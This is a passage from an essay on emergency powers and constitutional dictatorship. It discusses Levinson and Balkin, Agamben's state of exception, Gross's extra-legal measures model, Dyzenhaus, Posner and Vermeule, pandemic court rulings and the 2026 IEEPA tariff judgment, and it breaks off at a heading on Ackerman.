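Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin, two American constitutional lawyers, revised Rossiter's idea to fit a government in which emergency authority rarely sits with one person. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (2010), they define it as a system, or part of one, that lets a person or institution make binding decisions and apply them "unhindered by timely legal checks". Their definition requires neither a great national crisis nor the purpose of restoring normal government, so it also covers routine powers that Rossiter would have left out.

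In the American pattern, unlike the Roman one, the president who will use the new powers usually announces the crisis himself and asks Congress for them. Congress grants them by statute and seldom repeals them, so later presidents can use them in quite different circumstances. In an early instance, Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a statute that Congress had passed in 1917 to prevent trade with wartime enemies. Such presidents need not claim a right to override the law, because the law already gives them discretion that nobody can review in practice.

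The other half of Levinson and Balkin's revision is the idea of "distributed dictatorships", in which modern government spreads unreviewable power among agencies and officials, each with a special expertise. Their examples are the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis and the Centers for Disease Control's power to impose quarantines.

Rossiter's rules are harder to apply when emergency powers are spread among agencies. The rules assume a dictatorship that visibly begins and ends, but an agency may use its powers under an old statute without any national declaration. The agency may also decide for itself whether the conditions for using them are met, which Rossiter's rule against self-appointment was meant to prevent. When several agencies act on the same crisis, each can say that another was responsible for the result.

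Dividing emergency powers among agencies also gives some protection. The central bank cannot quarantine anyone and the public health agency cannot rescue a bank, so a single agency would find it hard to take over the state. An official with one defined task is in this respect closer to a Roman dictator than Rossiter's president is. The danger increases if one person can direct all the agencies.

Levinson and Balkin propose that lawmakers design the structure of emergency power in advance, because they cannot always foresee the emergencies. This resembles the usual answer to Schmitt, that lawmakers can set a procedure for emergencies without predicting them. Applied to the pattern Levinson and Balkin describe, the proposal would mean putting expiry dates on the statutes that grant the powers as well as on each declared emergency, and having someone other than the agency certify that the conditions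 are met. Rossiter's six proposals for the United States took a different course. According to Ogden, he wanted the country to formally recognise the presidency as the seat of emergency power and to make the president specially accountable for it.

The two lawyers later disagreed about how far the United States had moved toward constitutional dictatorship. *A Republic, If We Can Keep It*, a review of a later book by the pair, reports Levinson's view that the country has reached the beginnings of one under the president. He points to the breakdown of Congress. Balkin denies that there is yet a constitutional crisis, which he thinks begins when politicians stop saying they will obey the law and the courts. Both could be right, since a president can hold excessive power that Congress lawfully gave him. But if Levinson is right about Congress, Rossiter's plan loses the body he expected to begin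 and end each emergency.

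## Agamben and the permanent state of exception

Rossiter feared that emergency powers would become permanent. In *State of Exception* (2005, first published in Italian in 2003), Agamben argues that they already have. He traces how Western governments turned a temporary measure for wars and revolts into a normal way of governing. He also claims that the exception lies neither inside nor outside the legal order. If he is right, rules like Rossiter's cannot contain emergency power, because it works by suspending rules.

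Agamben's main contemporary example was a military order that President George W. Bush issued on 13 November 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress had passed a few weeks earlier, let the attorney general detain foreigners suspected of endangering national security but required him to charge or expel them within seven days. Bush's order allowed indefinite detention and trial by military commission. In a lecture version of *State of Exception*, Agamben pointed out that the Taliban fighters whom American forces captured in Afghanistan were neither prisoners of war nor people accused of a crime, but simply "detainees", a label that carried no rights under any body of law.

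### Neither inside nor outside the law

In *Legalizing Lawlessness*, a review of the book, Humphreys (2006) explains that Agamben rejects two familiar views. The first, which Rossiter held, is that emergency powers are part of the law. Human rights treaties reflect this view when they set conditions for derogation. The second is that an emergency is a fact beyond the law's reach, which a constitution can at most acknowledge.

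Agamben thinks it is too simple to place the state of exception either inside or outside the law. While the law is suspended, no rule governs what officials do, so their acts are not properly inside it. But the officials still claim legal authority, and people must obey them, so the acts are not plainly outside it either. Schmitt had seen the same difficulty and relied on the sovereign's decision to keep the exception connected to the legal order, but Agamben thinks this connection is a fiction.

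He describes the result in three terms:

- **Force of law without law.** Lawyers say that a decree has the "force of law" when it binds people as a statute would. In the state of exception, Agamben argues, this binding force separates from law altogether. Statutes remain valid but nobody applies them, while orders that are not law bind everyone. He cites Adolf Eichmann's insistence that the Führer's words had the force of law.
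- **The zone of indistinction.** This is a situation in which nobody can tell whether an official is applying a rule or breaking one. A guard who refuses a detainee a lawyer is in such a zone if no rule either permits or forbids the refusal.
- **Bare life.** Agamben, in *The Omnibus Homo Sacer*, takes this idea from *homo sacer*, a figure in archaic Roman law whom anyone could kill but nobody could sacrifice. The law dealt with such a man only by withdrawing its protection. In modern terms, bare life is the condition of someone whom a state holds in its power without granting any status that limits what it may do to him.

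Franks (2007), in *Guantanamo Forever*, applies these ideas to a case from before the September 2001 attacks. After a coup in Haiti in 1991, the US Coast Guard picked up refugees at sea and took them to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. One woman, called Yvonne Pascal in the book Franks reviews, had miscarried after soldiers beat her. American officials accepted that she had a credible fear of persecution, but when she tested positive for HIV, they told her she would stay at the base indefinitely. The government argued that the constitutional right to due process did not apply there because the base was outside the United States. The Haitians were entirely subject to the whims of camp officials, who treated them sometimes very well and sometimes very badly.

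### The standstill of law

Agamben starts with the Roman *iustitium*, rather than with the Roman dictator as most writers on emergency power do. He reads the word literally as a standstill of law, on the model of "solstice". In his account, the Senate passed its final decree, declared a *tumultus* (a state of internal disorder) and then proclaimed a *iustitium*. Cicero asked for one when Mark Antony was at war with the Senate's allies in 43 BC. Agamben thinks proclaiming a *iustitium* suspended the law itself, including the ban on killing citizens without a trial, although historians usually translate the word as a closing of the courts.

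Agamben argues that a dictator was an official whose powers came from the law, whereas the *iustitium* created no office and only deactivated the law. A magistrate who killed a citizen during an *iustitium* was neither carrying out the law nor breaking it, and Agamben coins the word "un-executing" for this.

The choice of model affects where one looks for danger. Agamben denies that Hitler was technically a dictator, since the president had lawfully appointed him chancellor. The Nazis never repealed the Weimar Constitution but built a second structure of power beside it, which depended on the decree of February 1933. Rossiter's rules mostly concern whoever holds the emergency powers, so they might not cover a danger of this kind.

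The Roman history is much more doubtful. Lahusen (2020), in *De justitio*, calls Agamben's interpretation wrong and sees little to support it in Roman law. His main evidence comes from how later lawyers used the *iustitium*, including one in 1688 at the Imperial Chamber Court, one of the highest courts of the Holy Roman Empire. He finds that the *iustitium* was a moment when legal norms were at their strongest. Brandi Cordasco Salmena, a scholar of Roman law, denies that the Roman constitution could have recognised emergency legislation of this sort.

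The best-known Roman cases also fit Agamben's account badly. In Livy, the dictator Cincinnatus halted the courts, so the *iustitium* and the dictatorship were not alternatives. He supposedly did this more than three centuries before the Senate first used its final decree. The Romans tried Opimius and exiled Cicero for killing citizens under the decree. Agamben could answer, correctly, that nobody knew beforehand whether such killings were crimes. But the Romans argued about how the law applied to the killings, which they could hardly have done if there had been no law.

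Agamben's defenders can say that he uses the *iustitium* as a model for understanding later cases and doesn't claim that modern governments inherited it. If so, his errors about Roman history don't refute the theory, but the Roman example is also no evidence for it.

### Benjamin against Schmitt

Agamben takes his main argument against Schmitt from the German critic Walter Benjamin. In the eighth of his 1940 theses on the concept of history, Benjamin wrote that the oppressed know the state of exception to be "not the exception but the rule". He called for a "real" state of exception, which would help the struggle against fascism.

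Agamben reads this as a refutation of Schmitt. Schmitt's sovereign suspends the law so that it can apply again once conditions are normal. This requires a normal period distinct from the exception. If the exception never ends, the suspension no longer serves any rule and cannot coherently be placed within the legal order, which leaves only violence with a legal pretext. On this reading, Benjamin's "real" exception removes the pretext and breaks the link between violence and law.

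Agamben also reverses the usual account of influence between Schmitt and Benjamin. Scholars had been embarrassed that Benjamin, a man of the left, cited Schmitt's theory of sovereignty with approval in his book on German tragic drama. Agamben suggests that Schmitt was answering Benjamin's earlier essay, *Critique of Violence* (1921), in which Benjamin imagined a "pure" violence that neither made law nor preserved it. Schmitt could bring such violence back under the sovereign by treating every act of it as an exception. The evidence is circumstantial, chiefly that Schmitt knew the journal that published the essay.

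The argument against Schmitt is good when an exception really is permanent. The Reichstag Fire Decree stayed in force for twelve years, and no one in power intended to restore the rights it had suspended. But the argument cannot show that other countries are in the same position, and neither can Benjamin's thesis. He was writing about people whom ordinary law had never protected, which is a different complaint from saying that governments issue too many emergency decrees.

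### The objection to Rossiter

Rossiter ended his book by saying that no sacrifice is too great for democracy, "least of all the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself", a line that Franks puts at the head of her review. Agamben objects that the measures meant to save a democratic constitution are the same ones that ruin it. He also notes that Rossiter kept recommending emergency powers even though he expected them to become the rule in the atomic age.

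This is a sound warning. In July 1932 Papen used Article 48 to take over the Prussian police, supposedly to restore order, and six months later the police were under a government that included Hitler. But Agamben goes further and concludes from Weimar that constitutional dictatorship is a transitional phase that "leads inevitably" to a totalitarian regime.

One of Agamben's own examples counts against this. On 3 August 1914 the Swiss parliament gave the government unlimited power to protect the country's security and neutrality. He notes that this power was vaguer and broader than the powers some governments at war received. Switzerland did not become totalitarian, and neither did Britain, where voters removed Churchill from office in July 1945 after five years of sweeping wartime powers.

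Agamben could reply that such countries changed in a less visible way. In his lecture he says that governments now routinely make law by decree and ask parliament to ratify it afterwards, so that the French republic is no longer parliamentary but "governmental". In *The Omnibus Homo Sacer* he says that the link he sees between democracy and totalitarianism is philosophical and does not erase the enormous differences in their history. That position is reasonable, but it is incompatible with "inevitably", which is a prediction.

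### Testing the historical evidence

Agamben's fullest evidence comes from France. Under the state of siege of 1914, parliament did not sit for the first six months of the war. In 1924 the Poincaré government obtained special financial powers to defend the franc, and in 1935 the Laval government issued more than five hundred decrees with the force of law. The left called this practice fascist, but in June 1937 the left-wing prime minister Léon Blum asked for similar powers. Agamben concludes that emergency legislation had spread from war to economics and that every party had accepted it. He agrees that normal parliamentary procedure was suspended until the Third Republic fell in 1940.

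The spread of emergency powers from war to economics is well documented, and Roosevelt's bank closure is another example. The claim that parliamentary procedure was suspended is weaker. The French parliament put a four-month limit on the powers of 1924. In 1937 it refused Blum's request for emergency powers and he resigned, which could not have happened if the executive had controlled parliament.

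Agamben wrongly says that the German Reichstag did not meet again after its dissolution in June 1932 until the Nazis took power. Voters elected a new Reichstag that July. In September, before Hindenburg dissolved it, the new Reichstag passed a motion of no confidence in Chancellor Papen by 512 votes to 42, although its deputies could not unite behind a replacement.

Some of the Italian evidence concerns the emergency the government declared after an earthquake destroyed Messina in 1908. La Torre (2012), in *The Collapse of the Rule of Law*, describes how Russian sailors who had come to help enforced cruel measures of their own before the Italian army arrived, and how lawyers later disputed whether the government's measures were legal. The exception in Messina was real, but it arose partly because the town's institutions had collapsed.

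Humphreys found estimates that about 30 countries were under some form of emergency in 1978 and 70 in 1986, though most countries were still not under one. He doubts that such counts bear much on Agamben's main argument, which he thinks lacks evidence and clear definition. Prozorov, in *Agamben and Politics*, also warns that Agamben rarely discusses concrete events.

Agamben's thesis is hard to test against later French history. He acknowledges that no president has used Article 16 since 1961, which looks like evidence against him, but he argues that governments have replaced declared exceptions with "security" as a normal technique. If both declaring an emergency and not declaring one support the thesis, no record could refute it. A better test is whether particular emergency powers pass into ordinary law. France is a strong example for Agamben, since its parliament ended a two-year state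 of emergency over terrorism in November 2017 only after making several of the police's emergency powers permanent. The American emergencies that presidents renew every year also support him.

### Telling one emergency from another

*Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception* argues that Agamben's theory gives those who accept it no way to judge whether a particular emergency is tolerable. If all legal order is suspended, there is no standard for deciding what should come next, and a totalitarian outcome is as possible as a democratic one.

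Humphreys criticizes Agamben on more practical grounds, for treating parliamentary control as a side issue and ignoring the courts. In one survey of 147 countries, the executive could declare an emergency alone in 50 and needed parliament to confirm the decision in another 49. This difference would matter a great deal to Rossiter but not to Agamben, because he thinks the suspension itself is the problem.

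Two rulings from 2004 suggest that the difference matters to the people detained. In Britain, the Law Lords accepted that there was an emergency, but ruled that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial was disproportionate and discriminatory, since citizens could be terrorists too. In the United States, the Supreme Court held that prisoners at Guantánamo could ask a court to review their detention.

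Humphreys, writing in 2006, thought neither ruling was decisive. The British government replaced detention with house arrest and electronic tags, and in December 2005 Congress took away the right of prisoners held by the United States to have a court review their detention. These facts support Agamben. But in 2008 the Supreme Court struck down a later law of this kind and restored the right. The victory was limited because the prison stayed open, but prisoners who can challenge their detention in court are no longer wholly outside the law.

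### Room for resistance

A related complaint is that Agamben's theory leaves people no way to respond to the state of exception. *Lawless Sovereignty* (2009) notes that his analysis implies someone should challenge sovereign power but doesn't explain how. In *From Schmitt to Foucault*, Raimondi (2016) thinks that most writing on the exception looks only at governments' expanded powers. She turns to Michel Foucault, the French philosopher from whom Agamben took much of his interest in power over life, because Foucault held that power always meets resistance.

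Officials in an emergency have discretion, as Agamben says, but *Emergency Politics* (2009), by the political theorist Bonnie Honig, describes one who used it to protect people. During the American Red Scare of 1919 and 1920, the Justice Department arrested thousands of foreign radicals for deportation. The deportations needed the approval of Louis Post, a senior Labor Department official, who insisted on strict procedure and cancelled more than a thousand of them.

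A group of Yale law students and their professor, Harold Koh, sued the government on behalf of the Haitians held at Guantánamo, and in 1993 a federal judge ruled for the detainees. Yvonne Pascal and the others with HIV entered the United States. Franks reports that the students lost a separate case about returning refugees directly to Haiti, and that the 1993 ruling was later vacated, so it did not protect the prisoners who arrived in 2002.

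Agamben would not regard such cases as an answer, because he isn't trying to improve emergency law. Humphreys quotes the end of the book, where Agamben says that law has "contaminated" politics and hopes for political action free of it. Even revolution offers little hope in his early work, which Flohr (2023), in *Stasis*, reads as explaining why twentieth-century revolutions supposedly had to fail. Agamben acknowledges that the new politics "remains largely to be invented", so it offers little help to people who are detained now.

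### The Covid writings

According to Lundgren and colleagues, Italy was the first country to declare a state of emergency over Covid-19, on 31 January 2020. On 26 February, after the government had sealed off several northern towns, Agamben published a short article called *The Invention of an Epidemic*. Citing a statement from Italy's National Research Council that most infections were mild, he called the measures irrational and unjustified. He suggested that governments had exhausted terrorism as a reason for exceptional measures and that an epidemic gave them an ideal pretext. By the end of March, more than 12,000 people in Italy had died of Covid-19.

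The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, a friend of Agamben's, replied the next day that the virus was deadlier than influenza and that there was no vaccine. Nancy agreed that exceptions were becoming the rule, but thought governments were only doing what a closely connected world forced them to do. He added that Agamben had once advised him against the heart transplant that saved his life. The Italian philosopher Roberto Esposito, who shares Agamben's interest in power over life, thought the confusion in Italy looked more like a breakdown of public authority than a totalitarian takeover.

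In March Agamben answered his critics that the question was what the response did to ethics and politics, not how serious the disease was. Italians had given up work, friendship and even funerals to avoid falling ill, which to him showed a society that valued only bare life. This raises a real moral question, especially about people who died alone. But many Italians stayed at home to protect their parents and neighbours, which is not the same as valuing only survival. In May he compared professors who agreed to teach online to those who had sworn loyalty to the Fascist regime in 1931. Salzani's *Unauthorized Freedom* describes how opponents of vaccination rules later made such comparisons common, casting themselves as victims of a Nazi-like dictatorship.

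Anyone could have misjudged the virus in February, so Agamben's mistake does not refute his theory. His March reply is more damaging because, if the seriousness of the danger is irrelevant, the theory must describe real and invented emergencies in the same way.

Agamben's theory also has trouble distinguishing between legal responses, because its terms apply equally to Italy and Hungary. Italy's first emergency decree let officials adopt almost any containment measure. After lawyers criticised it, the government replaced it in late March 2020 with one that listed the permitted restrictions and limited each to thirty days at a time, though it could renew them. In the same week, Hungary's parliament gave Viktor Orbán's government power to rule by decree with no end date. Hungary ended that arrangement in June, but its government declared a new emergency in 2022 over the war in Ukraine. The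 seven questions bring out these differences, especially in who could stop the measures and how long they lasted.

Agamben's fear of permanence had some basis even in Italy. A statute limited a state of emergency to two years, but as that limit approached, the government extended the emergency by a further decree. The emergency expired on 31 March 2022, after 26 months.

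## Acting outside the law, trusting courts, or trusting politics

Agamben does not explain who could restrain a government during an emergency. Other writers have proposed three answers: that officials may break the law if the public judges them afterwards, that courts should keep emergency government lawful, or that only elections and public opinion can restrain a president in a crisis.

### Locke and Jefferson on breaking the law

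John Locke set out the classic case for acting outside the law in chapter 14 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defined prerogative as the executive's power to act for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes against the law. Like Rousseau later, he argued that lawmakers cannot foresee everything. He also argued that following a law rigidly can do harm. For example, when a house is on fire, it may be right to pull down an innocent neighbour's house to stop the flames.

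In Locke's theory, a ruler needs no specific approval before or after using prerogative. Gross (2003) points out in *Chaos and Rules* that Locke assumed the people had consented in advance to any use of prerogative that served them. If the ruler abused it, they had no judge to appeal to and could only revolt, which is no remedy for a single unlawful arrest. Locke also thought good rulers could endanger liberty, because people let them do as they liked and worse successors then claimed the same freedom as a right.

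Thomas Jefferson made the official bear more of the risk. In an 1810 letter to John Colvin, he wrote that obeying the written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one, because losing the country by obeying the law would mean losing the law too. His example was George Washington, who fired cannon at a citizen's house during the battle of Germantown because the enemy was attacking his army from it. Jefferson thought that an officer who goes beyond the law acts at his own risk and must rely on his country to treat him justly.

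Gross finds three conditions for acting outside the law in Jefferson's writings: the danger must be extreme, the act must benefit the country, and the people or Congress must approve it afterwards. Jefferson acted this way in 1807, after a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake*. Congress was in recess, so he bought munitions with money it had not granted and later asked it to approve the spending. He was less open about the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, admitting in a private letter that he believed it exceeded the federal government's powers.

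### Gross's model, step by step

Gross's extra-legal measures model is a stricter version of Jefferson's procedure, intended for violent crises such as wars and terrorist attacks:

1. An official who believes that the law prevents her from averting a catastrophe breaks it.
2. She publicly discloses what she did and admits that it was unlawful.
3. She submits to the judgment of the public or its elected representatives.
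4. They either ratify her act or leave her to face the consequences, which may include resignation, a lawsuit or prison.

Ratification can occur when a legislature passes an act of indemnity, prosecutors decline to bring charges, a jury acquits, or voters re-elect a politician who has admitted what she did. Ratification may excuse the official without making her act lawful, and her victim may still obtain compensation.

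Gross's main example is a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and will not reveal where it is. He assumes the police are certain that she is guilty and that torture would make her talk. He expects them to torture her whatever the law says, but he would still keep the ban on torture absolute. The interrogators would have to decide whether preventing the explosion was worth risking prosecution. Gross deliberately leaves them unsure whether they would be forgiven, because officials who can count on forgiveness have less reason to hesitate.

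One alternative is a law that permits torture in such cases, perhaps with a judge's warrant. Gross rejects this because he thinks emergency exceptions change ordinary law. Once a court has explained why a harsh measure is lawful, a later government can cite its reasoning in a milder case. Emergency powers can also pass into ordinary law, as some of France's did in 2017. If an official instead admits that she broke the law, the rule still applies in full to everyone else.

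Gross uses *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 Supreme Court case, to show that an act can be ratified and still be illegal. During naval hostilities with France, Congress had authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order to his captains also covered ships sailing from them. Captain George Little helped capture the *Flying Fish*, a Danish vessel that had just left a French port. The Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and that Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807.

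The case fits the model imperfectly. Little had followed orders and did not knowingly break the law, and Adams, who gave the order, paid nothing. Andrew Jackson's case fits better. As a general in New Orleans in 1815, he ignored a court order to produce a prisoner and jailed the judge who had issued it. The judge later fined him $1,000, which Jackson paid himself. Congress repaid him with interest 29 years later, after he had served two terms as president.

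### Will officials confess?

The disclosure step is the weakest part of Gross's model, because an official who might go to prison has a strong reason to keep quiet or to claim that she acted lawfully. Gross expects the police in his example to do one or the other. He observes that since Lincoln, presidents who wanted emergency powers have always claimed that the constitution already gave them those powers.

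In August 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote secret opinions that defined torture very narrowly and allowed the CIA to use waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, in interrogations. Congress later gave interrogators a legal defence if they had reasonably relied on such advice. The episode supports Gross's fear that governments will distort the law to fit what they want to do. But it also suggests that officials will seldom use his remedy of openly admitting that they broke the law, since those who can get a favourable legal opinion do not need to.

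Personal liability is weaker in practice than in theory. American officials can be sued individually for violating constitutional rights, but the government almost always pays on their behalf. Gross accepts this and still defends the principle of personal liability, but its deterrent effect depends on what officials expect to happen to them.

Ackerman objects that lawlessness may escalate once a society has embraced it. An official whom the public thanks for one crime may be more willing to commit another, and her successors may remember that she was thanked but forget how serious the danger was. The threat of punishment can also make an official less willing to give up power. Cato had promised to prosecute Caesar once Caesar gave up his command, which gave him another reason to keep his army.

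Gross could reply that legal emergency powers escalate too, and that officials who use them run no personal risk. Whether his model is safer depends on whether the public can still punish the official after the crisis, and whether it is willing to when the victims are unpopular. American voters re-elected Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, two years after he authorised the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Even if that vote counts as ratification, the people removed had little say in it.

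The model therefore needs officials who confess, a public that can find out the facts, and institutions that those officials do not control. Gross does not define the "appropriate circumstances" for breaking the law, so officials have to judge these as well.

### Dyzenhaus on black holes and grey holes

Dyzenhaus thinks that officials should never act outside the law, even if they confess afterwards. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he distinguishes legal black holes, where no legal controls exist, from grey holes, where controls exist in form but do not restrain the government. The Bush administration tried to create a black hole at Guantánamo when it argued that no American court could hear the prisoners' cases.

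A British case from the Second World War shows how a grey hole can arise. A regulation let the home secretary detain anyone whom he had "reasonable cause to believe" to be of hostile origin or associations. Robert Liversidge, a detainee, asked for the reasons. In 1941 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by four to one that the home secretary needed only a good-faith belief that he had reasonable cause. Liversidge got his hearing, but no evidence about him could have changed the result. Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that the regulation required actual reasonable cause, which a court could examine.

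Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse than black holes, because a government can point to a token hearing as proof that it obeyed the law. Gross also fears that judges will damage the law by approving emergency measures. He would keep such measures outside the law, whereas Dyzenhaus wants judges to refuse approval unless the measures are subject to real legal controls.

For Dyzenhaus, the rule of law includes principles such as fairness, equality and the duty to give reasons. Judges should assume that a statute respects these principles unless it clearly says otherwise. If parliament has plainly overridden them, judges should say so in public, so that politicians have to defend the decision.

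He expects parliament to help the courts do this, since it can create new bodies to deal with the practical difficulties. One of his examples is Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, founded in 1997 to hear cases that involve secret evidence. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the person concerned, but generally may not speak to that person after seeing it.

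### The Belmarsh judgment

The commission's work became much more controversial after the September 2001 attacks. That December the British parliament let the home secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial if he could not deport them, for example because they might be tortured at home. To do this, the government derogated from the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. The suspects, several of whom were in Belmarsh prison in London, could leave at any time for a country that would take them, and two did.

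Nine Law Lords, the judges of the House of Lords, ruled on the case on 16 December 2004. They first had to decide whether an emergency threatened "the life of the nation". Seven agreed with the government that one did, and another had serious doubts but would not rule against the government on that ground. Only Lord Hoffmann rejected the government's view. He agreed that terrorists could kill many people, but he did not think they threatened Britain's existence as a free society.

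Eight of the nine judges nevertheless ruled against the detentions. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, noted that the government dealt with British citizens who posed a similar threat without detaining them, and had not explained why the same methods would not work for foreigners. He also found it odd to call a man too dangerous to leave at liberty in London but let him go free in France. He concluded that the measure was discriminatory and went further than the emergency strictly required. Three of the four suicide bombers who attacked London the following July had been born in Britain, which supports his point that a power over foreigners did not match the threat.

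The Law Lords cancelled the derogation order, but they could not strike down the statute. Under the Human Rights Act they could only declare it incompatible with the convention and leave parliament to respond. The detainees stayed in custody for almost three more months. The detention power was due to expire in March 2005 unless parliament renewed it, and the government decided to replace it with curfews and electronic tags for citizens and foreigners alike.

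This is good evidence for Dyzenhaus. Britain's highest court examined a national security measure closely, and the government gave it up although the court could not compel it to. The expiry date helped, because to keep the power, ministers would have had to ask parliament to renew it just after the judges had condemned it. But some of the men had already spent three years in prison.

The commission could also be called a grey hole. Ian Macdonald, one of the special advocates, resigned soon after the ruling because he thought his role gave false legitimacy to indefinite detention. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that some detainees had not been told enough of the case against them to answer it.

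Dyzenhaus's approach requires judges who can see the evidence and are willing to question the government's reasons, and a government that responds to rulings against it. The Law Lords were much more willing to question how the government had used its power than to decide whether there was an emergency. Their deference on whether there was an emergency left the government largely free to judge that for itself.

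### Posner and Vermeule's case for politics

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that it is a mistake to rely on courts or legislatures, because neither can effectively constrain a modern president in a crisis. Judges hear cases late, know less than the executive and fear the consequences of being wrong. Legislators have similar problems, so they give the president broad powers and criticise him later.

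Their examples include the financial crisis of 2008. The US House of Representatives rejected the first rescue bill on 29 September, and stock prices fell sharply. Four days later Congress passed a revised version, which gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The Treasury soon used much of the money to buy shares in banks instead. In December, after the Senate failed to pass a rescue for the carmakers, the Bush administration lent them money from the same fund.

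Vermeule also replied to Dyzenhaus in a 2009 article, *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, arguing that black and grey holes are unavoidable. The main American statute on court review of government agencies exempts military authority exercised in the field in wartime, and its general standards, such as the ban on "arbitrary" action, become easier to satisfy when judges fear a disaster. Belmarsh counts against the stronger form of this argument, because the government lost that case even though the "strictly required" standard was also flexible.

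Posner and Vermeule also claim that courts and legislatures *should not* try to constrain the president in a crisis. If judges know less than the executive, their interventions may do more harm than good. But this argument doesn't apply to every question, since a judge who can't predict the next attack may still be able to see that a policy treats two equally dangerous people differently.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule accept much of Schmitt's argument that law cannot govern an emergency, but deny that this leads to tyranny. They argue that presidents want re-election or a good reputation, and need the cooperation of voters, party colleagues and officials. A president whom the public distrusts will struggle to get support even for sensible measures, so he may choose to limit himself. In June 1940, for instance, Roosevelt appointed two prominent Republicans to run the War and Navy departments,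 which made it easier to believe that his preparations for war were not a party manoeuvre.

For this to work, voters have to know what the president is doing. The *New York Times* learned before the 2004 election that the Bush administration was intercepting Americans' international communications without warrants. It held the story for about a year at the administration's request, so voters re-elected Bush without knowing about the programme. Politics also does little for people who cannot vote, like the foreigners in Belmarsh. Above all, it requires elections to be held on time and opponents to speak freely, and a president who dislikes political constraints can use emergency powers to interfere with both. Someone else then has to protect the political process, and courts are an obvious candidate.

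### Courts during the pandemic

*The Pandemic Constitution* (Abiri and Guidi 2021) surveys judicial responses to Covid-19 in the United States and elsewhere. Most courts deferred to governments at first, either by upholding their measures or by staying silent. Some resisted, but not systematically. American judges relied heavily on a 1905 Supreme Court decision that had let a city require smallpox vaccination.

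Posner and Vermeule would predict the early deference, but it did not last everywhere. In March 2020 Israel's government authorised its internal security service to track the phones of infected people. The High Court ruled in late April that this could not continue without legislation, and parliament passed a law that July. The judges could decide that parliament had to authorise the tracking without knowing more about the virus than the government did.

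In May 2020, the US Supreme Court declined by five to four to block California's limits on church attendance. In November, it blocked stricter limits in New York by the same margin. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the two decisions and voted with the new majority. This change in membership probably mattered at least as much as any tendency of judges to become bolder as a crisis continues.

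Courts may also find it easier to review pandemic measures than counterterrorism measures. *The Bound Executive*, by Ginsburg and Versteeg, points out that theories of emergency power are presented as covering all crises but seem to be modelled on national security. Governments fight terrorists partly in secret, whereas a public health order works only if people know about it and follow it, often for months. Abiri and Guidi argue that this need for cooperation makes judicial review more useful, since people may trust a restriction more after a court has upheld it.

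They propose that courts should defer to the executive at the start of a pandemic and scrutinise its measures more closely as time passes, but should never defer on limits to political rights or changes to democratic procedures. Their survey includes some examples that support this exception, such as new laws against "misinformation" that governments could use to punish their critics. The proposal is a sensible compromise between the two theories, because judges would protect the elections and free speech on which political constraints depend. Its weakness is that deference in the first weeks may allow harm that no later ruling can repair.

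### The tariff judgment

In 2025 President Donald Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. The act lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring a national emergency over an unusual foreign threat. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. The tariffs were at least 10 per cent, and for a time the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145 per cent.

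Small businesses and twelve states sued over tariffs imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the statute did not authorise any tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Other statutes that let presidents impose tariffs do so explicitly and with limits, such as a maximum of 15 per cent for 150 days. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, and no president had used it to impose any in the almost fifty years before these.

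The government argued that courts should read emergency statutes generously. Roberts disagreed and quoted a warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", which came from a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. He noted that dozens of emergencies under IEEPA were still in force, including the first, declared more than four decades earlier over the hostage crisis in Iran. But only two other justices joined this part of his opinion, so it lacks the authority of a majority.

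The ruling is a problem for Posner and Vermeule, since a court ended one of the president's main economic policies during a declared emergency. They could answer that there was no real crisis, since the United States had run trade deficits for decades and the justices were not deciding in the week after an attack. This reply is fair, but it limits their theory to acute crises, and someone has to decide which crises are acute. The U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on the government's claim that no court could review the president's declaration, and it left open whether drug trafficking and trade deficits were emergencies.

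Some evidence also points to political constraints. In November 2025, shortly after his party lost elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey, Trump exempted beef, coffee and other foods from many of the tariffs, although no court had ordered him to. Voters may have obtained this relief because grocery prices affected nearly all of them. The small importers who sued had far fewer votes and more reason to go to court.

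But the courts were slow. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), those rulings were put on hold and the government kept collecting the tariffs during the appeal. The Supreme Court did not say in its opinion how importers would get their money back.

The justices' votes also raise doubts about their neutrality. In 2023 the Court rejected President Joe Biden's attempt to cancel $430 billion of student debt under a different emergency statute. Only Roberts and Justices Barrett and Neil Gorsuch voted against both presidents. The other six each voted for the president from the party that had appointed them and against the other president. Gorsuch pointed out that three of his colleagues had read earlier emergency statutes much more broadly than they now read IEEPA. The statutes differed, so the pattern does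 not prove bias, but it should concern anyone who relies on courts to control emergency powers.

The president kept much of his emergency authority even after his defeat. The principal dissent argued that he could impose most of the same tariffs under other statutes, though these have limits and procedures that IEEPA lacks. The Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* reports that Trump ended separate IEEPA tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the national emergency he had declared over Cuba. Congress can pass a resolution to end such an emergency, but the president can veto it, and an override takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

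## Ackerman's emergency constitution

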